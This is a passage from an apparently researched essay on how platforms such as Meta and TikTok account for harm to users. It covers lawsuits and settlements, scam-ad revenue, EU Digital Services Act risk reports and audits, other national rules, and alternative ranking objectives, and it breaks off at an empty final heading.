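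A New Mexico court later ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and how it handled hate speech. That case did not concern whether feeds are addictive. Other leaked documents describe Meta's revenue from scam advertisements, but none of these verdicts was based on fraud.

In August, four states took Meta to federal trial on behalf of a group of 29, alleging that it had designed its apps to be addictive to children, known the risks and hidden them. The trial might have tested more of the internal evidence, but Meta settled about a week in, for $17 billion and new safety measures covering 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payments run over ten years (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Tennessee's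 case also ended in a settlement.

ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the deal, subject to court approval, sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. Meta urged its rivals to adopt similar measures, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage that Biedscheid described.

A settlement can change a product sooner than a verdict that is under appeal for years, but it leaves the disputed facts undecided. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had only begun to testify when the states and Meta settled, and the jury never heard from Zuckerberg.

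## How companies account for risk, and where harm to users enters

Verdicts and settlements make companies pay for some harm to users. Large companies try to anticipate such costs through enterprise risk management, a procedure for finding and ranking the uncertainties that could affect the whole business. Staff list possible events and estimate how likely and how serious each would be. Managers then decide whether to avoid, reduce, insure against or accept each risk.

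The best-known guidelines for managing risk are ISO 31000, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as *Risk management* (2018). They define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and whether it counts as an opportunity or a threat depends on the organisation's objectives. If a platform's only objective is revenue, an increase in fraudulent advertisers is an opportunity as long as they pay for their ads.

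The definition allows a company to count harm to users. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* gives the same definition in material on safety culture, where the main objective is to keep people from getting hurt. InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces an earlier ISO note that lists health and safety goals as possible objectives, alongside financial and environmental ones. A platform could aim for fewer than one user in 100,000 to lose money to fraud each month. It would then list a ranking change that endangered this target as a risk, even if the change cost the company nothing. Without such an objective, the company lists harm to users only when that harm could lead to lost users, fines, damages or a worse reputation.

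### A harmful change that pays

Suppose a ranking change would earn a company $100 million and do $300 million of harm to its users. Some users would leave, which would cost the company $20 million. Its lawyers estimate a 10% chance that it will have to pay for the full harm and a 90% chance that it will pay nothing.

| $ million | Company | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | +100 | |
| Harm to users | | −300 |
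| Cost of departures | −20 | |
| Expected damages (10% of 300) | −30 | +30 |
| **Total** | **+50** | **−270** |

The company counts a cost of $50 million, a sixth of the harm, and releases the change. Its arithmetic is correct, but the company and its users together are $220 million worse off.

The company would decide against the change once expected damages exceed the $80 million that remains after departures. If damages are $300 million, the chance of having to pay them must be above 80/300, or about 27%. Liability can therefore stop a harmful change without covering all of the harm, if the change isn't too profitable. If the change earned $250 million before departures, the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 77%.

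Delay weakens the deterrent. If damages are due in eight years and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, it values a $300 million payment at about $140 million today, and the threshold rises from 27% to 57%. A larger award can strengthen the deterrent. If the chance of payment is 10%, an immediate award would have to exceed $800 million, or 2.7 times the harm, to deter the company. This is one argument for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

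Real managers may be more cautious than this, either because they give a scandal more weight than its expected cost or because they refuse to profit from hurting people. But the example is also optimistic in assuming that the company knows about the $300 million, since a company that has never measured the harm cannot make this calculation.

### What companies tell their investors

American law requires public companies to describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities in an annual report, Form 10-K. These risk factors take up about 35 pages of Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025).

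In its quarterly report filed on 30 April 2026, Meta lists "activities that threaten people's safety or well-being" among the risks of its work on AI, and mentions younger users in particular. In the same sentence, it tells investors that such harms could damage its business, reputation or financial results. Meta also lists limits on advertising to under-18s and the enforcement of its own advertising rules among the things that could reduce advertising revenue. It warns that its decisions about how to distribute its apps may hurt users, and that growth, engagement and revenue could suffer as a result.

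One passage does mention an effect on users separately from the effect on the company, but there the threat to users comes from regulators. Meta warns that further European restrictions on personalised advertising could make its service much worse for users there and reduce its revenue.

Meta's report is for shareholders, and the law requires it to cover risks to their investment, so this wording doesn't prove that Meta's managers care only about revenue. But the report is little help to someone who wants to know how many users a product has harmed.

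*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar emphasis in a much larger set of reports. The researchers searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "recommender system". The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read and classified 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms, among them Amazon, Netflix, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet.

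| Type of AI risk | Sentences per filing, ten largest technology firms | Sentences per filing, all 50 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 17 | 11 |
| Competitive | 11 | 8 |
| Reputational | 2 | 2 |
| Societal | 8 | 5 |

Even the figures for societal risk overstate companies' attention to users, because they include cyberattacks, some of which threaten the company itself. The largest technology firms tended to attribute societal harms to misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies must disclose only what is material to the business or its investors, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage them from admitting more. The study covers AI in general, however, and would miss a sentence about compulsive scrolling that used none of its search terms.

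### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta weighed its income from fraudulent ads against the likely penalties. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. The documents dated from 2021 to 2025 and came from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

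| Subject of the document | Figure | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Projected revenue in 2024 from ads for scams and banned goods | 10.1% of the total, about $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true share was lower |
| Revenue from scam ads with a higher legal risk | $3.5 billion every six months | No specific reply |
| Expected regulatory penalties | Up to $1 billion | No specific reply |
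| Most revenue that the team vetting advertisers could cost Meta in the first half of 2025 | 0.15% of the total, about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

According to the document with the $3.5 billion figure, this revenue almost certainly exceeds "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was company policy. Meta regarded fines as certain but small compared with the revenue, unlike the damages in the invented example, which would have been large but were unlikely. Even a $1 billion fine every year would have left Meta with $6 billion of the $7 billion that these ads brought in annually.

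The documents also describe how Meta decided which frauds to prioritize. In 2022 it rated scam ads as a "low severity" problem that gave people a bad experience. It told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue. Someone who loses their savings to an unknown investment firm may suffer just as much as someone who trusted a fake celebrity, but Meta has less commercial reason to prevent that loss because it is less likely to upset a public figure or advertiser.

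By 2025 scams had the highest possible score in Meta's internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. These are all risks to the company, so a fraud with many victims could score low if neither regulators nor the press had noticed it.

Part of the problem was that Meta's software matched ads to people's apparent interests, so anyone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more.

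Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. To see what that threshold implies, let p be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the harm from leaving a fraudster in place and B the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser. A ban is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If Meta could only ban advertisers or leave them alone, the 95% rule (p = 0.95) would make sense only if a wrongful ban were 19 times as harmful as a missed fraudster (B = 19H). But Meta could also make suspected fraudsters pay more to win its advertising auctions. This surcharge worked like a tax on suspected fraud, except that Meta kept the money. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly, which suggests that the surcharge did more than raise money.

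If each blocked ad had cost Meta its full price, the $135 million limit would have let the team remove less than 4% of the $3.5 billion in ads with a higher legal risk. Another advertiser usually takes the empty space, so the team could have removed more. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. But its total revenue grew to $201 billion in 2025 (Meta, 2026), and 7.3% of that is still $14.7 billion.

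Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have moved faster. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had traced about 19% of its revenue from China to scams and other banned ads. A special team reduced this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to one document, Meta asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the big-spending advertising partners behind many of the offending accounts, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

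Stone called the documents a selective view and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall is some evidence of progress, but people may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages. Stone's objection to the 10.1% figure is stronger, because the estimate included illegal gambling and some legitimate ads. Meta's revenue from scams also does not show how much the victims lost.

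### Is liability closing the gap?

Defenders of commercial objectives can reply that harming users is becoming more expensive, and Taiwan's experience supports them. In 2024 its regulators told Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Because the fine applied to each ad, Meta could not offset it by selling more ads. Where no law required it to verify everyone, Meta held back. It estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and in 2025 it cancelled a planned announcement that it would do so.

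Taiwan's digital ministry said investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonations by 94%. The ministry had also introduced a scanning system and a reporting portal, so verification wasn't the only cause. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's advertising system showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries, and according to one document, the harm would move with them.

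In Japan, officials who were considering regulation looked for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Meta's staff instead worked out which search terms people used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. As Stone pointed out, this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But the documents describe the aim as making scams "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists, and Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta feared. When a penalty depends on what officials can find, a company has a reason to remove the ads they are likely to see before it removes others.

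American lawsuits may raise the cost further. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Santa Clara County in California and the Consumer Federation of America had filed similar cases earlier that year. Rhode Island wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. Taking back the profits alone would not deter a company that expected to lose only some of its cases, since it would keep the profits from the rest.

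Meta may still avoid paying. It argues that Section 230 protects it against the Consumer Federation's claims, but the federation disagrees, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Some plaintiffs therefore allege that Meta did more than carry other people's ads. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a proposed class action by three users who say that Meta actively helped to create, place and target fraudulent ads. When a Reuters reporter bought test ads for an implausible investment, Meta's software offered to add the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" But in another case, over ads that impersonated two financial professionals, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

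The 2026 verdicts and settlements involve large sums, but the companies also have large revenues. Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states averages $1.7 billion a year over ten years, or about 0.8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Whether that is enough to change a decision depends on how much the harmful features earn, which outsiders don't know.

Liability could come closest to covering the full loss in cases of fraud, because victims can show how much money they sent. Meta estimated that European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. If that is an annual figure, it exceeds the $7 billion a year that Meta earned worldwide from the riskiest scam ads. Time that users regret spending is much harder to price, and few people would sue over an hour a week. Liability can also discourage a company from measuring harm, because a plaintiff could use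 the internal estimates that help staff prevent harm as evidence that managers knew about it.

### Reports that cover effects on people

Reporting rules can require companies to report harm to people whether or not they expect to pay for it. A matter is financially material if it could affect the company's finances enough to interest investors. It has impact materiality if the company's effects on people or the environment are significant. Under double materiality, a company has to report a matter that meets either test. For the invented ranking change, a financial report would cover the $50 million in expected costs, while an impact report would cover the $300 million in harm.

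The EU adopted double materiality in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive and the accompanying standards. One of these, ESRS S4, is about consumers and end-users. The original 2023 version covered matters such as privacy, personal safety, the protection of children and responsible marketing. A company with significant effects in these areas had to describe its policies, complaint channels, actions and targets. Scam ads and feeds that harm teenagers could both qualify. But the company makes the first judgement about which effects are significant, and the standard doesn't require it to change what its recommender maximises.

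In 2026 the EU greatly reduced the number of companies that have to report. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, the earlier rules covered large companies that met any two of three criteria: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees. A company now has to exceed both €450 million in turnover and 1,000 employees, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). A booking site with a turnover of €200 million and 600 staff would therefore no longer have to report. The largest platforms earn far more than the new turnover minimum.

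The reports will also contain less information. The revised standards keep double materiality, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*, but the EU's advisory body, EFRAG, proposed removing 61% of the mandatory items. Under the European Commission's later *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), companies can generally avoid assessing each effect separately, and may in certain circumstances leave out information that would seriously damage their commercial position. A platform might try to use this exemption to avoid disclosing its revenue from scam ads.

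EFRAG estimated that its version of the cuts would save companies about a third of their reporting costs over five years, and readers may find a serious harm more easily in a shorter report. But readers who want to compare platforms will have to wait until 2029 for the first reports from parent companies outside the EU, such as Meta. Those companies start with reports for 2028, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Omnibus I update*. EU companies first report under the narrower rules for 2027.

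## Risk assessments and audits that start from the user

Sustainability reports cover a company's effects on people and the environment in general. The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, deals with online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Booking.com. These companies must assess serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, whether or not that harm could cost the company money.

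### What the law requires

The DSA lets companies choose what their recommenders maximise, but it requires the largest platforms to:

1. publish the main parameters of each recommender in plain language (Article 27);
2. offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests or behaviour (Article 38);
3. assess "systemic risks" every year, including how the recommender's design affects them (Article 34);
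4. adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks (Article 35);
5. undergo a yearly independent audit at their own expense (Article 37).

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. If the company then disobeys the Commission's decision, the Commission can add penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

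Users learn little from a recommender's published parameters if the company leaves out the weights. Changing only the weights in X's formula reversed the order of the orchid tip and the jibe. KPMG, which also carries out Digital Services Act audits, reviewed 23 of them in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). It found no negative opinions on recommender transparency in the second year, although many platforms still gave too little detail about weighting.

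A feed without profiling helps only the people who choose it, and only about a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had chosen the chronological feed. It may not be safer either, since chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram showed people more content from untrustworthy sources during the 2020 US election.

### Compulsive use in TikTok's risk report

The duties to assess and reduce risk could have a larger effect, because they apply to the feed that most people use. TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 report that recommender systems may contribute to extended use, which can harm the well-being of both teenagers and adults. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok attributes the risk for adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". That wording treats users' habits, more than the feed,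 as the cause.

TikTok then gives a single set of risk ratings for minors and adults to a group of problems that includes extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates severity as medium-high, probability as "likely", and overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The overall rating might well stay the same if late-night use doubled while dangerous challenges disappeared.

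The safeguards include a screen-time dashboard, well-being prompts, fewer notifications for minors and a tool that lets parents block the app at certain times. TikTok also uses what it calls dispersion, which is meant to stop the feed from showing a series of similar videos on topics that could be harmful when repeated. The report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok allows.

There is little evidence that these safeguards work. By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags, about 1.5% of the 170 million EU users that a spokesman cited in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). The report also counts the user-reported videos that TikTok removed over nine months, 20,766 under its rules on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its rules on dangerous activities. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, argue that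 nobody can tell from such totals whether the safeguards work. As Isola explains, the removals are especially uninformative about dispersion because it applies to videos that TikTok's rules allow. None of these figures measures how long people stay or whether they wanted to stop sooner.

TikTok has collected more useful data. Chapman and Steinberg compared the risk report with documents from American lawsuits, including an internal study in which 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Another document classed more than six hours a day as "objective harmful usage". Most guardrail metrics are meant to stop a new feature from harming users or revenue, but TikTok used one to limit how much its new screen-time tools could reduce heavy use. When it approved the tools, it accepted a fall of no more than 5% in the time that minors and excessive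 users spent on the app, or up to about 12 minutes for someone who watched for four hours a day.

Some of these documents predate TikTok's current tools, many describe only American users, and most became public because they supported the plaintiffs' case. But they show that the company can measure compulsive use by age and time of day, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why its European report lacks such figures.

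TikTok may also have been able to measure whether dispersion works. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show how much the changes reduced long runs of similar videos. But withholding such changes for a long time can put users at risk. One member of the control group, Chase Nasca, had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in February 2022 at the age of 16.

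### What auditors check, and who pays them

TikTok was one of 19 services that received a negative overall audit opinion in 2025. That result is weak evidence of a problem with compulsive use, because an audit covers dozens of obligations and a platform can fail on unrelated ones. For example, in 43% of the audits, auditors gave a negative opinion on how platforms notify people of decisions about content they have reported.

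Auditors were less critical on systemic risk. Going by KPMG's percentages, seven of 23 audits ended in a positive opinion on the measures against these risks, ten in a positive opinion with comments, two in a negative opinion, and four in no conclusion. Several auditors of social networks declined to judge the risk assessments or the safeguards because the Commission was already investigating them, so the public got no independent opinion on some of the services where one mattered most.

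Auditors also treated these investigations inconsistently. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

A positive audit opinion doesn't mean that a feed is safe. The stated purpose of the 2025 audit report published by X is to evaluate the company's "systems and processes". A company can have a thorough procedure for assessing compulsive use and still have a feed that many people struggle to stop using. KPMG found that platforms still had trouble connecting their safeguards to anything measurable.

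The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The fee can't depend on the result, a firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and it can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. But a firm that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient.

Evidence from another industry suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully,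 and the factories then polluted less. Nobody has run a similar experiment with DSA audits, where paid auditors do find fault and have issued many negative overall opinions. But they find fault most often where a breach is easy to define, such as a missing notice, and compulsive use, unlike pollution, has no measurable legal limit.

Studies of the risk reports have reached fairly consistent conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called the first round an important step towards transparency, because major platforms had never published such assessments before. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, Google acknowledged, for instance, that YouTube's design may stimulate behavioural addiction. But Chapman and Steinberg found that the first two years of reports focused on what users post and gave no figures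 to show whether safeguards worked. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on elections and public debate between the two rounds.

Most of these critics belong to organisations that campaign for stronger regulation or advise on it. Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to write cautiously. Still, European officials with access to internal data reached a similar view of TikTok. One told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that they had found "really serious shortcomings" in several of its risk reports.

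### The Commission's findings in 2026

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 about how feeds hold people's attention. The table draws on the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) for February; Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) and Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026) for July; and Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) for November.

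| Findings | What the company failed to do, in the Commission's view | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's addictive design, 6 February | Assess how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users. It disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
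| Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | Adequately reduce the risks of infinite scroll and autoplay to mental health, including children's | Turn off both features by default |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes", 6 November | Assess how the feed leads people into long runs of videos on subjects such as sadness or body image, and prevent this effectively | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

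TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). All three sets of findings are preliminary, and Meta also has the right to respond before the Commission decides. A fine at the 6% limit would cost Meta about $12 billion. The Commission opened the TikTok investigation in February 2024.

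The November findings go furthest because they concern what the recommender learns from. According to the Commission, TikTok's algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something. Someone who taps "not interested" on a dieting video but then watches the next one to the end may therefore keep getting dieting videos. Officials told Martin that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. A 2022 Mozilla study similarly found that YouTube's "Dislike" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons did little to prevent unwanted recommendations.

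Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and analysed about 20,000 of them with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. That choice makes the case harder to win than one about illegal content, but it fits the problem better, since a single video about what someone eats in a day is usually harmless.

The DSA doesn't ban infinite scroll or ranking by viewing time, so the case against TikTok depends largely on what the Commission has to prove, a question lawyers at Slaughter and May raised after the February findings. Under Article 34, failing to examine a foreseeable risk properly is itself a breach. The Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok makes the average user unhappy, so the small average effects in deactivation studies are a weak defence. A breach of Article 35 is harder to prove, because the Commission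 must show that TikTok's measures weren't effective, and the law gives no figure for how effective they must be.

Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Verfassungsblog (2026) noted in March that the Commission had not published its full February findings. Officials also keep their testing methods for the November case secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, which is sensible but prevents researchers from repeating the tests.

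### Rules in the United States and Britain

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also starts from harm to people in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework lists damage to a person's rights, physical or psychological safety and economic opportunities, alongside harm to organisations and the environment. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a shopping recommender, a team would assign responsibility for the risk, identify who could lose money, choose a way to measure those losses and decide what to do about them. The framework is voluntary and sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could follow every step, find that a scam costs each victim $500, and decide to tolerate it.

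Britain's Online Safety Act is binding, though it protects adults much less than children. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from harmful content, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under Ofcom's codes, platforms with a significant risk of such content must set their recommenders to keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. This rule directly changes what a recommender shows, whatever its objective, but it deals mainly with types of content. A feed of harmless football clips that keeps a child awake until two in the morning would comply, although companies must consider in their risk assessments how features such as autoplay affect the time children spend on the service.

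California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (2024) regulates the feed itself. Unless a parent agrees, platforms may not show minors an "addictive feed", defined roughly as one that selects posts using information about the user or their device. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law standing but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. The court did not decide whether the feed rule violates any particular company's free-speech rights, and Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges that November. Until 2027 the feed rule covers only users a company knows are minors. After that, companies must establish users' ages.

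California's rule is easier to check than the DSA's because an inspector can find out whether a teenager's feed uses personal data without measuring anyone's well-being. It is also cruder, because it bans a personalised feed that a teenager values as well as one that keeps them up all night.

### Testing for a named harm

A more precise approach is scenario-based auditing, which Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling proposed for the DSA in 2023. The auditor describes one specific way a recommender could hurt someone, then works out how to test for it. Auditors could draw such scenarios from *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023), which describes six ways recommenders may contribute to systemic risks and includes questions to put to companies, such as how far a "not interested" button influences the ranking.

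The table applies the method to late-night use, with invented numbers.

| Step | Worked case |
|---|---|
| Name a harm | A 15-year-old who meant to stop at 11 p.m. is still watching after midnight on school nights. |
| Define an indicator | The share of users aged 13 to 17 who, in an average week, use the app after midnight on at least three school nights and say they had meant to stop earlier |
| Choose a test | For eight weeks, 20,000 randomly chosen teenagers keep the current feed, while another 20,000 get one that ignores viewing time and doesn't autoplay after 11 p.m. |
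| Set a threshold | The current feed fails if it raises the indicator by more than 1 percentage point. |

Suppose the indicator is 12% with the current feed and 9% with the alternative. The difference is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6, so the current feed clearly fails. On a platform with a million teenage users, it would keep about 30,000 more of them up later than they intended than the alternative would. The company then tries two remedies on similar groups. An optional reminder lowers the indicator to 11.8%, still far above the limit. A break that is on by default lowers it to 9.3%, and the feed passes.

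TikTok's report gives its engagement risks a residual rating of "medium", but nobody can say what result would have changed that rating. In the worked case, the auditor sets the limit before seeing the data, so the company can't decide afterwards that 3 points is acceptable. Szymielewicz and Głowacka write that outside auditors often can't tell whether a harm comes from the recommender's design or from people's own habits. Random assignment deals with this problem because both groups of teenagers have the same habits on average, so the difference between them must come from the feed.

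Choosing the threshold is still a value judgement. A limit of 1 point would accept 10,000 affected teenagers out of a million, and a company that sets its own limit may choose 5 points. A regulator could set it instead, as it would for pollution. Teenagers may give inaccurate answers, and a company might satisfy the test by shifting late-night use to just before midnight. The method can also miss harms that nobody thought to name. An audit built around sleep wouldn't detect investment scams, which would need a different indicator, such as money lost per 100,000 users. Only the platform can run this experiment on its own recommender, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation as well as its data.

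### Do the rules change what recommenders maximise?

So far, the DSA has changed features more clearly than objectives. The best example is TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people with points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, partly because TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first assessing its risks. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to keep the programme out of the EU permanently (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*). According to KPMG, several platforms have also stopped showing advertisements to minors, to be sure of complying with a ban on targeting them. That removes part of the commercial reason to keep teenagers scrolling, though a company may still want them as future adult users.

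By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by January 2026. Only three investigations had ended, two in binding commitments and one in the fine against X, which wasn't about how it ranks posts. A company could reasonably have concluded that it needed to write better reports but didn't need to change its main feed's objective.

The 2026 findings could change that calculation. If the Commission ordered a company to stop using viewing time and the company refused, daily penalties could reach 5% of its worldwide turnover until it complied. Complying would save the company money unless the change cost more than the penalties. This is a much stronger incentive than a single fine, which a company can treat as a cost of doing business.

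The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would write part of this into law by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could let a platform comply by adding one survey question with a tiny weight and keeping the rest of its formula. Even a complete ban on using viewing time as a signal might achieve little if TikTok replaced it with likes, shares and return visits, because videos that people watch compulsively can raise those too.

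## Alternative objectives and how they performed in tests

Some proposed alternatives to ranking by viewing time add signals to the ranking formula, such as survey answers or quality ratings. Others change the formula to subtract points for harm or cap how much harm a feed may do. Companies could also judge changes over a year instead of two weeks, or let users or outside software choose the ranking.

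### Survey answers and quality ratings

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports on a workshop of 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform can't ask about every post, so it trains a model on the answers to predict the rest, much as it predicts likes. It can then add the predicted answers to its ranking formula.

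These predictions are weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. They can still help, because a feed shows only a small selection of posts. If answers follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers would get actual answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by people's actual answers, so a platform that had to predict them would probably get weaker results.

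Facebook had some success in internal tests. For 15 days in 2020, it added predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It also tried predicting whether people would dislike a post, partly from how often they dismissed posts by tapping an X in the corner. Using this prediction reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10% and led to a 3.3% rise in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time.

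Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Platforms also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms had tried different wordings until the answers matched their existing measures of quality. This is a reasonable way to check a question, but a company could also search for the wording that makes its current feed look best. Users have less chance to manipulate a survey because the platform chooses respondents at random.

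A quality rating describes a post regardless of who sees it. Paid raters may supply the rating, or a model may estimate it, as when LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Most platforms give such ratings substantial weight, even though this can reduce engagement at first. The workshop's participants generally believed that many kinds of quality rating raise retention in the long run.

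The best public evidence for that belief is still YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's penalties for clickbait, both of which produced gains after an early loss. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted in 2026 also named content quality as an area where short tests can mislead. Their view is only partial confirmation, because Sigerson and Cunningham worked on both papers and the later one relies on some of the same cases. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms said at least one of their survey predictions was correlated with long-term retention, but other survey predictions were not, and the paper identifies no clear public evidence.

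Higher retention also doesn't show that users are better off. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and users who had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being stayed the same. A company is therefore more likely to see results if it targets a particular bad experience than if it tries to make its users happier overall.

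### When a penalty for harm changes nothing

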